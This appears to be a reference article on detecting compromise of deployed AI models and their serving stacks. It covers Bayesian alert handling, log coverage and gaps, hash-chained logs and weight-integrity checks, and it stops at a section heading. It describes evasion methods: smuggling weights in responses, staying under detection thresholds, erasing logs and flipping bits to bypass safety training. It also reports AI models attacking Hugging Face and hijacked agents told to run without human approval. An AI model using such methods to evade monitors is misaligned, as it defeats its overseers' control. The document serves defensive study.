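# Detecting compromise of deployed AI models and their serving infrastructure from monitoring signals

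## What counts as a compromise, and why it has to be inferred

Detecting compromise of a deployed AI model means judging from logs, alerts and tests whether an unauthorised party has altered the model, is stealing a copy of it, or controls part of the infrastructure that runs it. Most of the methods come from intrusion detection, a branch of computer security that dates from about 1980. The AI case is unusual because the most valuable asset is one very large file that has to stay loaded on machines that answer public requests, and because their output varies by chance even when nothing is wrong.

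### Weights and the serving stack

A large language model consists mainly of its *weights*, a long list of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on massive datasets. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, puts the storage they need at terabytes and cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who gets the file avoids that expense, but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand word-fragments, and the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation), which the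 structure of the weights may reveal. With these, the thief can use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that weights, unlike research know-how, are a discrete digital artefact that a company can gather in one place and guard. Deployment makes them harder to guard because decrypted weights have to sit in the working memory of machines that take requests from outside. Running a trained model on a user's request (*inference*) needs full access to the weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for large models.

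Those machines belong to the *serving stack*, which is the hardware and software that load the weights and answer requests, along with the gateways, credentials and storage around them. A request arrives at a gateway, which checks the caller's credentials and passes it towards an inference server, where the model runs on specialised chips. For a hardened installation, NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* adds an encrypted store for the model files and a key service that releases the decryption key only after *attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware about what code or data a machine has loaded. The parts hold different secrets, so what an intruder can do depends a good deal on which part they have entered. In a post on its design work, for example, Anthropic separates an API server from the inference server, and only the inference server receives the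 weights.

### Four states of compromise

From here on, a *compromise* is any of four states: an unauthorised party has altered the weights, is copying them out, has broken into a serving machine, or holds a working key. The last two both give control of part of the serving stack, but they count as separate states because they leave different traces.

An intruder who can write to the model store or to a server's memory can alter the model's weights so that it behaves differently, perhaps only on certain inputs. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), a lawyers' guide to incident response, warns that such a model produces no clean log entry showing the tampering, and that its outputs shift in ways that are hard to tell from ordinary drift. The warning is fair for anyone who sees only the model's answers, but too pessimistic for a stored weights file, because comparing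 the file with a known good copy can show whether it was altered.

Copying a model's weights leaves the file unchanged, and the model's answers may remain good. Any trace would be in *egress*, the data leaving the data centre or the secured network. RAND counts the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than that of a password. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that inference providers must let hundreds of gigabytes flow in and out each day to operate, and a thief can hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking responses.

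Rinberg and colleagues note that an intruder needs to compromise only one inference server to leak the model's weights or return manipulated answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add that users' private prompts can leak too. To detect such an intruder, the operator looks for unfamiliar processes, failed attestation, or answers that a trusted copy of the model does not reproduce.

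The abuse of credentials or of a gateway is the most ordinary of the four. The security company Sysdig (2026) coined the word *LLMjacking* for the use of stolen credentials to reach a victim's language model. In one attack Sysdig observed, intruders stole cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a web framework, and used them to target ten hosted model services. They meant to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid. The weights and servers can be intact in such a case, so a detector that monitors only the machines will miss the evidence in the usage records and the bill.

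These states can occur together. An attacker who controls a server may use it to copy or change the weights, and one who wants both money and the model may do all of this at once. Four conditions that can each be present or absent give sixteen combinations, including safe operation, so a model of the problem must either list the combinations that matter or keep a separate probability for each condition.

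Compromises also differ in what the operator can repair. The operator can replace altered weights with a clean copy if it kept one from before the intrusion. It can wipe and rebuild a server and revoke a stolen key, but it can't undo the intruder's reading of prompts or spending of money. Nor can it retrieve a stolen copy of the weights. RAND knew in 2024 of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Once the last piece of the weights has been copied out, the thief can withdraw and the stack goes back to normal, so there is nothing further to detect when the harm begins.

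### States, observations and beliefs

The system's true condition, safe or compromised in some way, is its *hidden state*. The term comes from hidden Markov models, a family of statistical models. *Using Hidden Markov Models to Evaluate the Risks of Intrusions*, by Årnes, Valeur and colleagues, applied them to network security and gave each host (a single machine on the network) four possible states: good, probed, attacked and compromised. These are stages of an attack, whereas the four states above sort compromises by what the intruder has obtained, and an operator may well want to track both.

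The operator sees only *observations*, such as a log line, a traffic count or a test result. *Telemetry* means all the measurements that the system emits. An *alert* is a record that a detector creates when activity matches a rule or departs from normal. The operator uses the observations to form a *belief*, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far.

How far one observation should move that belief depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is under compromise than under normal operation. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, even if it looks alarming. In replay, for example, the operator re-runs a logged request on a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and compares the two answers. A mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering, because honest servers often produce one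 too. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models and found at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of complete responses from honest servers. Small numerical differences between machines can change which token is chosen when the choice is close. A mismatch can therefore multiply the odds of compromise by at most about 2.4 on the model with the fewest mismatches, and by at most about 1.15 on the model with the most.

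Two rates determine the ratio for a detector that either fires or doesn't. The *detection rate* is the share of compromised cases on which it fires, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of uncompromised cases on which it fires. A false-alarm rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of alerts are genuine, and the example below shows how far from 99% the true share can be.

*Detection delay* is the time from the start of a compromise to the moment the operator declares it. This delay can decide whether a theft succeeds. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) counts an attack as failed only if the defender detects it before the whole model is out, and assumes a fixed chance of detection per unit of time. Suppose that chance is 5% a day. A copy that takes ten days then escapes detection about 60% of the time, and one that takes five days about 77%. Rinberg and colleagues describe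 two extremes: ten thousand servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights could finish before any human can intervene, while a leak that lasts years may deliver a model that nobody wants any more. An incident team has a chance in the cases in between, which take days or weeks. In the incidents behind Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before detection, up from 11. That figure covers breaches of every kind, so it is weak evidence about AI companies, but with a 14-day delay, a copy that takes a week would finish before anyone detected it.

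### The base-rate problem

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for updating a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write C for compromised, S for safe and y for the observation:

P(C | y) / P(S | y) = [P(C) / P(S)] × [P(y | C) / P(y | S)]

The odds after an observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Odds of *o* convert to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

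Suppose that one host-day in 10,000 is compromised, where a host-day is one machine watched for one day. A detector fires on 90% of compromised days and 1% of safe ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The odds of compromise are 1 to 9,999 before any alert, so after one alert they are 90 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

In a million host-days, 100 are compromised, and the detector fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 alerts is real. An operator with 10,000 servers would face about a hundred false alerts every day and roughly one true one.

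Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% only increases the probability of a compromise after one alert from 0.9% to 1.0%. For that probability to reach 50%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 11,000.

Axelsson (1999) brought this argument to the field in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The journal version of the following year, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies it to a small Unix installation that produces a million audit records a day. The installation suffers two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and fires on one innocent record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it fires on one in 1,000, about 2% are, and Axelsson remarks that by then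 nobody will care when the alarm goes off. The figures are assumptions and the detectors of the 1990s are long gone, but it remains true that when intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be.

The obvious remedy is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, proposes rules of this kind, called waiting-time policies. If a second alert is independent of the first, the likelihood ratios multiply to 90 × 90 = 8,100, and the probability rises to about 45%. A third independent alert would raise it to nearly 99%.

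"Independent" here means that, once the hidden state is fixed, knowing that one alert fired does not change the probability that the other will. This is the assumption in the calculation most likely to fail. Two detectors may read the same log, or a single faulty software release can disrupt the traffic statistics and the replay test at the same time. Rinberg and colleagues say that their method flags bugs as well as theft. The table shows what happens if the second detector still fires on 90% of the compromised days on which the first fired, but also repeats some of the first one's false alarms.

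| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| No observation yet | 1 | 0.01% |
| One alert | 90 | 0.9% |
| Two independent alerts | 8,100 | 45% |
| Two alerts, the second repeating 10% of the first's false alarms | 810 | 7.5% |
| Two alerts, the second repeating half of them | 162 | 1.6% |

An operator who multiplies ratios without checking for common causes can estimate a 45% chance of compromise when the evidence supports less than 2%. Dependencies between machines can cause the same error. Årnes and colleagues add up the risks of separate hosts and leave the dependencies between them to further work, which is a gap for a fleet of servers that share software, keys and administrators. Operators can reduce the problem by using a coarser unit of evidence. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues score whole responses, so they don't need to assume that the words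 within a response are independent.

### Few cases, missing records, and attackers who react

The worked example took its numbers as given, but in practice most of them are guesses. An operator has plenty of safe days to measure a false-alarm rate, but confirmed compromises are too rare to estimate the base rate with any confidence. Axelsson called the probabilities in the original argument subjective, and for AI serving stacks they still are. The two independent alerts above imply an 89% chance of compromise if the true base rate is one in 1,000, but only 7.5% if it is one in 100,000. The detection rate is also uncertain, because it is usually measured on staged attacks. In the large evaluation of detectors that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems under test.

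The evidence is also incomplete. Mandiant (2026) links the rise in its median to intruders who settle in edge devices, which sit at the border of a network and typically lack standard telemetry. If a machine records nothing, an absence of alerts is equally likely whether or not the machine is compromised (a likelihood ratio of 1), so their absence should not reassure an operator. Logs from a machine that an intruder controls may be worse than no logs, since the intruder can edit them. Legal 500 warns that a company renting its model from a vendor may have no contractual right to the vendor's help in an investigation.

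An attacker can also study the detector and adapt to it. Axelsson noted that an intruder can teach a self-adjusting system to regard illegitimate activity as normal, and can vary known techniques until they no longer match a stored signature. The intruder may itself be an AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's own models carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A detector that caught 90% of last year's attacks may catch far fewer from an opponent who knows its threshold and stays below it. Under any detection scheme, a thief must choose between a pace that risks discovery and one slow enough to go unnoticed. Rinberg and colleagues account for this by designing their scheme so that the unnoticed pace is too slow to be worthwhile.

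## What the serving stack records and what it misses

Most logs in a serving stack exist for billing and troubleshooting, so an operator using them as evidence of compromise has to know what each log contains and what besides a compromise could have produced the same entry.

### One request and the logs it leaves

When a customer's program sends a question to a hosted model, the gateway checks the API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. The gateway can log the key, the sender's address, the model requested and the number of tokens (word-fragments) in each direction. It may also keep the text if the operator's privacy promises allow it. Behind the gateway, services identify themselves to one another with cloud credentials, and the cloud provider can log which identity requested which permission. The inference server usually runs in a *container*, a packaged program with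 its own files that the operator can start and discard quickly. The host machine can record each new process, its command line and the process that started it.

The server must load the model before it can answer anything, which produces a load event and usually a read of the weights file in the storage system. While the model computes an answer, monitoring software records how busy the accelerator (the specialised chip) is. Network equipment can then log the answer's destination and size as it is sent.

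| Layer | What it can log | Compromise it bears on | Innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and API keys | Key, address, model, token counts, sometimes the text | Abuse of a working key | A customer launches a product and its traffic jumps |
| Identity and cloud credentials | New keys, permission requests, sign-in locations | Abuse of a working key | A scheduled key change |
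| Containers and processes | Process starts, command lines, file changes | Break-in on a serving machine | An engineer opens a shell to debug a release |
| Model loading | Model version, file digest, time | Altered weights | A new release |
| Accelerator use | Load, memory in use, power | Break-in, if the intruder runs its own work there | A traffic spike or a test run |
| Storage reads of weights | Identity, file, bytes read | Copying of the weights | An autoscaling event |
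| Network egress | Destination, bytes, timing | Copying of the weights, or a break-in | A traffic spike, or a copy of the model to a new region |

Autoscaling is probably the harmless event that complicates detection most. When demand rises, software starts more servers, and each one requests credentials, starts processes, reads the whole weights file and loads the model. Four or five logs change together for the same reason, so alerts from those logs are not independent.

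Matching events to a record of intended changes helps more than watching totals. Suppose autoscaling causes 200 full reads of the weights on a busy day. One extra read by a thief raises the count by only 0.5%, too little to notice, but it is the only read without a matching new server. Model loads can likewise be matched to approvals. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log that gives each model and deployment an identifier, so that an auditor can list every approval for a production system. A load event with no matching approval is much stronger evidence of compromise than a load event alone.

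Usage volume is a weak signal when an intruder uses few tokens. Crystal Morin of Sysdig says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that someone who uses two billion tokens a day on a stolen account may cause a visible spike, while a light user may go unseen. Probes are also weak evidence of a break-in. The security company GreyNoise set up a fake AI service and logged more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers targeted top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* (2026). Some of the senders asked how many states there are in the US to find out which model would answer. Scanners send such questions to any endpoint they can reach, whether or not anyone later breaks in, so the likelihood ratio of a single probe must be close to 1.

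Ready-made detection rules for AI servers are still immature. Splunk's *Ollama Possible Model Exfiltration Data Leakage* is a rule for Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. Splunk says the rule is meant to find callers who repeatedly ask for a model's configuration, and warns that health checks, dashboards and deployment tools do the same. But the search keeps only requests that took more than 55 seconds and doesn't check how often a caller asked, so it would flag a slow answer to an ordinary question and miss a burst of quick configuration queries. Splunk labels the rule experimental, ships it switched off and lists its tests as failing. Despite its name, the rule is also little help in detecting theft of the weights, because it covers requests for descriptions of the model, not reads of the weights file.

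### The LiteLLM intrusion

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that forwards requests to model providers. It may hold the providers' keys, the keys it issues to its own users and the password to its database. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes how intruders took over one such gateway in a case Microsoft investigated.

The first useful trace was in the process log, which showed the gateway program starting command shells and Python scripts. A gateway has little reason to do this when it is only routing requests. These processes read the gateway's settings, extracted the passwords and keys, and sent them to an outside address. Later entries recorded a program that ran from a temporary folder under the name of an ordinary system service, and a script that copied model settings and user keys out of the database. The intruders encoded this data and sent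 it in small pieces. They also added their login key to a service account and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. The network log showed periodic callbacks to outside addresses.

The intruders had therefore broken into a serving machine and obtained working keys, which are two of the four states of compromise. Gund and Maniath report no theft or alteration of weights, and a gateway that forwards requests to outside providers has no weights to steal. Storage reads and model loads would have looked normal. Accelerator use probably would have looked normal too, because the mining software tuned the machine's main processor.

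Gund and Maniath caution that a single match may come from an administrator's work, and advise treating a combination of gateway-started processes, access to secrets and outbound traffic as stronger evidence. That advice is sound, but nine of the ten log searches they publish use the same record of process activity, so an engineer repairing the gateway's database by hand could set off several at once. The tenth uses network connections and is closer to independent evidence, but it looks only for addresses from this campaign, so it would miss an intruder using a new address.

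The same post covers two other intrusions in which the process log was less informative. In RAGFlow, a system that lets a model search documents, the intruders inserted code into the application to capture provider keys as users entered them, so the theft ran inside a legitimate process. Microsoft could not tell which flaw had let the intruders run code, because the candidate code paths all belong to one service process and some of the recorded command lines were cut short. An odd outbound connection had appeared several days earlier without any new process, so the earlier warning came from network activity. In Kestra, a tool for scheduling automated tasks, the intruders ran a script without saving it as a file and put its output in the application's own storage.

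It can also be hard to tell whether two alerts belong to the same incident. On 12 June 2026, the security company Darktrace noticed cryptocurrency mining on a cloud machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy", which had permission to use Amazon's hosted models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Suspicious identity events followed a day later. Security Buzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* notes that Darktrace could not confirm a connection between the two. If they were linked, the intruder had credentials as well as access to the machine, and the operator would need to revoke keys as well as rebuild the server.

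### Hijacked models and the text of requests

In October 2026 the security company Symantec published a case in which nearly all the evidence was in the text of the requests. Symantec had run a *honeypot*, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the operators of an attack tool mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their entire working instructions, along with about 74 tool definitions. The instructions told the model to look for new targets, break into them, steal credentials and install mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

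One request could reveal this much because the client resends its configuration and the conversation at every turn, according to Zenity Labs, which captured similar traffic on exposed model servers. A gateway that stores full text would therefore record the attacker's plan, while one that stores only token counts would show an unusually long request, which a customer with a long document would also produce.

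The honeypot logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, most of them reconnaissance, attempts with stolen keys, or probes for configuration files. A decoy has no customers, so almost everything that reaches it is hostile and the base-rate problem hardly arises. Such requests would be much harder to pick out at a production gateway. The attackers also disguised their text. Symantec's sample described reading secret keys as routine development work, and the instructions Zenity Labs captured replaced "login bypass" with a bland technical term, so a search for suspicious words could miss both. A second request, with a hidden mining script, reached Symantec's decoy a day later from a different address, so an operator who groups requests by address would have treated it as unrelated to the first.

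The case is better evidence of the attackers' intent than of damage, because the decoy did not run their tools (Infosecurity Magazine, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, 2026) and Symantec did not say how many attackers or successful break-ins there were (TechRadar, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*).

Many real targets would have recorded less than the decoy did. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in more than 130 countries. A server that requires no key has no account to attach to a request, so most of the gateway and identity evidence in the table is never created. Malware can also reduce the evidence in the host's records. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* analyses a program that attackers sent to an Ollama decoy. The program ran from a part of the file system held in memory, used the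 name of a normal system process and limited its mining to half of the processor's capacity. It communicated through a peer-to-peer network, so defenders had no single control address to block. A host log could still record the scheduled task that restarted it every 15 minutes.

### Why entries are missing

Logs cost money to store, so operators delete them. Sophos (2026), a security company, analysed 661 incidents it handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Cases with logs missing because of short retention had doubled in a year. Sims, who summarised the findings for *Security Matters*, attributes the rise largely to firewalls that keep records for seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours. If a break-in is discovered after 14 days, the median delay Mandiant reports, a seven-day log no longer covers the first week, including the break-in. These figures describe companies in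 general, and AI operators may keep more.

Containers shorten the record further. When traffic falls, autoscaling software removes the extra containers, along with any logs or files stored only inside them. Removing a container may also remove the intruder. Gund and Maniath note that the modified RAGFlow application could survive a restart only if the changed files remained in place. An operator that replaces its containers every day may therefore clean up a break-in without learning that it happened.

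Some activity produces no readable entry. Ordinary monitoring records how much accelerator memory is in use but not what the memory contains, so changing a few of a model's billions of weights would not affect the reading. Checking weights in memory requires separate methods. Similarly, when network traffic is encrypted or encoded, the operator may see its destination and size but not its content.

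Busy networks also *sample*, keeping only a fraction of events. If equipment records one packet in 1,000, a callback of ten packets has about a 1% chance of leaving any trace, and a hundred callbacks have only a 63% chance. Sampled logs are far better at revealing a hasty copy of the weights than the small signals of the break-in that came before it. A terabyte sent in 1,500-byte packets takes about 670 million packets, of which the log would keep about 670,000.

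Finally, intruders delete logs. In an older set of cases, from January 2022 to mid-2023, Sophos (2023) found logs missing in nearly 42%. Intruders had disabled or wiped the logs in 82% of those, or about a third of all cases. The mining script that Symantec captured also included steps to erase logs. A sudden gap in the logs can be evidence of compromise, but a crashed logging program leaves the same gap, so statistical models of the hidden state have to allow for both explanations.

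### Tamper-evident logs

An operator can make log entries harder to delete by sending each one immediately to an *append-only* store, which accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. This works as long as the intruder can't take over the store. A *hash chain* helps the operator detect changes to old entries. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short digest. Changing one character of the data gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same digest.

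The version in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* works as follows. The first entry starts from a fixed value, "GENESIS". The software joins this value to the content of the entry and computes a digest, which it stores with the entry. For every later entry it uses the previous digest instead:

digest(n) = H(entry(n), digest(n − 1))

A verifier later repeats the whole calculation and reports the first entry whose stored digest doesn't match. Suppose entry 500 records an unexpected read of the weights, and an intruder changes the account name in it. The stored digest of entry 500 no longer matches. If the intruder recomputes it, the digest of entry 501 no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old one, and so on to the end of the log.

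An intruder who controls the log can recompute everything from entry 500 onwards or cut off the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log of this kind for screening genetic designs, explains that every shortened version of a valid chain is itself valid, so a truncated log looks like one that was never longer. The remedy is to regularly send the latest digest and the number of entries to a second party. The intruder can't change that copy, so a rewritten or shortened chain won't match it. Entries added since the last copy remain exposed, so an operator who sends a digest every hour could lose up to an hour of evidence.

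Changing keys can narrow that window. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces the method to work by Schneier and Kelsey in 1999. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it by a one-way calculation, and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives at entry 500 finds only the current key, so they can't forge entries 1 to 499 but can forge everything from then on. The method in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also protects only entries made before the compromise.

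Large logs often use a *Merkle tree* instead of a simple chain. The software hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, until one digest remains. *Right to History* (2026) uses this design because the length of a proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. To show that an entry belongs to a log of a million, the operator needs about 20 digests, whereas a plain chain requires checking every entry up to that point. A Merkle tree does not help detect events that were never logged.

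Digests cannot prove that the software logged every event, however they are arranged. If an intruder stops the logging program, reads the weights and restarts the program, the next entry links to the last one and the chain still verifies. A false entry also gets a valid digest. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the hash chain's result is what its design would lead one to expect at any sample size.

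Whether the records are complete therefore depends on where they are made. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* concludes that showing an absence of violations requires independent records that would reveal any violation, and suggests a gateway that no action can bypass. In a serving stack, the storage system can log reads of the weights outside the control of the servers that request them, and a network switch can count the bytes a server sends even if an intruder has turned off the server's own logging. But an intruder on an inference server can copy the weights already in its memory without reading the file again, so even a complete storage log would miss the copying. The switch would still count those bytes as they left the server, but mixed in with its ordinary responses.

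## Checking whether the weights have been changed

A weights file should not change after the developer releases it, so an operator can check it by exact comparison, which few other signals of compromise allow. The developer computes a digest of the file with a hash function, as in the tamper-evident logs above, and signs it with a private key. A server that loads the file computes the digest again and checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who can replace the weights can often also replace a digest stored beside them, but can't sign the new digest without the developer's private key.

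If the digests differ, the file has changed, but the cause may be a broken download or a mix-up of versions rather than an attack. The operator can usually rule out these two errors by fetching the file again. If the digests match, the server has read exactly the bytes that the developer signed, but the check can't detect tampering that happened before the signing.

### Checking the file at load time

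Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance as a reason to check a model before every use, not only when it arrives from outside. But these checks can be slow. They report that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an old 8.6 GB model with 1.6 billion weights. At that rate, hashing a terabyte would take about 50 minutes, a long delay when autoscaling starts a new server.

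Their remedy is to hash the weights on the GPU (graphics processor, the usual kind of accelerator). The software splits the model into blocks, hashes thousands of them at once and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The largest gains came with hash functions that ordinary processors handle slowly. For the common SHA-256 function, the gain on the same card was at most thirtyfold. They tested no model larger than GPT2-XL, so the speed for a model a thousand times larger is a guess.

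If the main processor hashes the weights before sending them to the GPU, an intruder can still change them on the way. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose hashing the copy in the GPU's own memory instead, as Gan and Ghodsi do. But Gan and Ghodsi consider only tampering before the weights reach that memory, and they assume that the machine doing the check has not been compromised, so their method does not protect against an intruder on the serving machine.

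### How a model can change after a clean check

An intruder can leave the central store untouched and give a different file to one *replica*, a server that runs its own copy of the model, so every replica has to check what it loads. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes such a check in a project that spread a model's training across many computers in different places. Each machine that generated text computed the SHA-256 digest of its assembled weights and discarded them if the digest differed from the one the training machines had published. The operators of the generating machines had a reason to use the right weights, because the project could penalise them for using wrong ones. But an intruder who controls a replica can make it report the correct digest while running something else.

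The inference program can also alter the model after loading an authentic file. Stojaczyk and Tinoco demonstrated this in *Hands Off* (2026) for Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring. They served a small model from disk and had the program import a malicious software library. While the program was preparing the model to answer questions, the library edited one of the model's weight matrices in GPU memory. The model's answer to the same question then changed in meaning, while the digest of the file on disk stayed the same.

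Weights can change without any program writing to them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, and rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can disturb neighbouring rows until a bit flips, an effect called *Rowhammer*. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips on a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000, and then tested single flips on five image-recognition models. In the worst of 50 attempts, flipping the bit that most affects a weight's scale cut the share of images labelled correctly from between 57% and 80% to 0.12% or less. Flips in less significant bits lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

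A subtle change to the weights is more worrying than one that makes the model get nearly everything wrong, which an operator would soon notice. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which flipping 5 to 25 chosen bits was enough to bypass a language model's safety training.

### Error correction as a defence and a signal

*Error-correcting code* (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Lin and colleagues reported that ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 GPU by 3–10% and used 6.5% of its memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out workstation GPUs with ECC off by default.

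A stronger attack the following year showed that ECC is not sufficient on these cards. With ECC off, Lin, Qu and colleagues (*GPUThor*, 2026) counted 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPU models. ECC could have corrected nearly all of them, but 387 blocks had two flips and two blocks had three, and ECC can fail to detect three flips in a block. With ECC on, the researchers still gained administrator rights on a machine with an A6000, which would let an intruder do far more than change a few weights.

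The tested cards with HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre accelerators, showed no bit flips, and the attacker needs permission to run programs on the GPU. So on present evidence, a company that serves a large model from its own data-centre hardware is much less exposed than one that rents shared workstation cards.

The GPU also counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise can warn the operator. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, relays the notice's advice to turn on ECC, isolate memory access, and watch for corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and replacements of faulty memory rows. An isolated error means little, because cosmic radiation also flips bits. Lin and colleagues add that the counter becomes unreliable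 after a few thousand errors, and that the GPU replaces a row only after detecting an error, so a silent triple flip does not trigger a replacement.

### Re-checking the weights in memory

*CloakLM* (2026) notes that a server copies the weights into GPU memory at start-up, reads them for every request and never modifies them. The weights' digest should therefore stay constant until the server shuts down, and any change indicates a fault or an attack.

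Operators can test for changes directly by periodically rehashing the weights in memory. *FATCAT* (2026), which studies faults that an attacker induces in a robot's memory hardware, recommends this because one fault at start-up can persist until shutdown. Hashing every weight for every request would be too slow, so the paper suggests hashing at intervals, hashing when the system is idle, or hashing only the layers that matter most for refusing harmful requests. The last option is risky if an attacker knows which layers the operator skips.

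The hashing speeds Gan and Ghodsi report suggest that a GPU would take roughly ten seconds to hash 80 GB of weights with SHA-256. Hashing all the weights once an hour would use about 0.3% of the GPU's time, and once a minute about 17%. An operator could instead hash a different hundredth of the weights each minute, which uses under 0.2% of the GPU's time and finds any lasting change within 100 minutes. An intruder who restores the original weights between checks is harder to catch. If the altered weights are in place 10% of the time, one full check at a random moment has a 10% chance of finding the change, and 22 such checks raise the chance to 90%.

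Some schemes save time by protecting only part of the model. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that selects the most sensitive weights, uses a secret key to compute a short code from them, and repeatedly compares that code with a stored copy. Tahmasivand and colleagues doubt that such methods will work on language models, which have far more weights and a different structure.

Purpose-built hardware could check the weights every time they are read from memory, but operators can't add the necessary circuits to chips they already own. *SILK* (2026) proposes an accelerator that verifies segments of the weights as they are loaded, using *message authentication codes*, which are digests that depend on a secret key. For a model with half a billion weights, the checks added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design, though the checking circuits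 took up 28% more area.

*LM-Fix* runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the numbers from its last layer with a stored reference, which requires no new hardware or hashing. A changed weight alters these numbers even when the model would still choose the same word, so the test is more sensitive than checking the answer. Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped 500,000 single bits in each of ten models. The results below are for running the test after every user request.

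| Length of test input | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The paper's abstract claims detection of more than 94% of single bit flips, but at 200 tokens the detection rate is below that for five of the ten models. This shortfall is less serious because most of the missed flips were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. The test also caught every trial of two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips, though only on one model.

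False alarms are the harder problem. *LM-Fix* requires the numbers to match exactly, and its experiments ran on a single type of GPU. Uncompromised servers often produce different outputs in seeded replay because of small numerical differences, so an operator with mixed hardware would probably need a separate reference for each configuration and would have to run the test the same way every time.

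After an alarm, the location of the change can help explain its cause. One flipped bit in an arbitrary place looks like a hardware fault, while several in sensitive layers look deliberate. *BitFlipScope* can trace a fault to a layer or a bit if the operator has a clean copy of the model. Without one, it can only trace the fault to a larger block. *LM-Fix* can repair up to 50 altered weights per layer more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. An operator who has any suspicion of an attack should save a copy of the altered memory first, because the repair destroys the evidence.

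A model can give corrupted answers even when its weights and the serving program are intact. Servers save intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as a standard set of instructions, and a flipped bit in those results affects every request that reuses them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each saved block and checking the hash at every reuse. If the hash has changed, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the weights.

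### Tracing writes and attesting the machine

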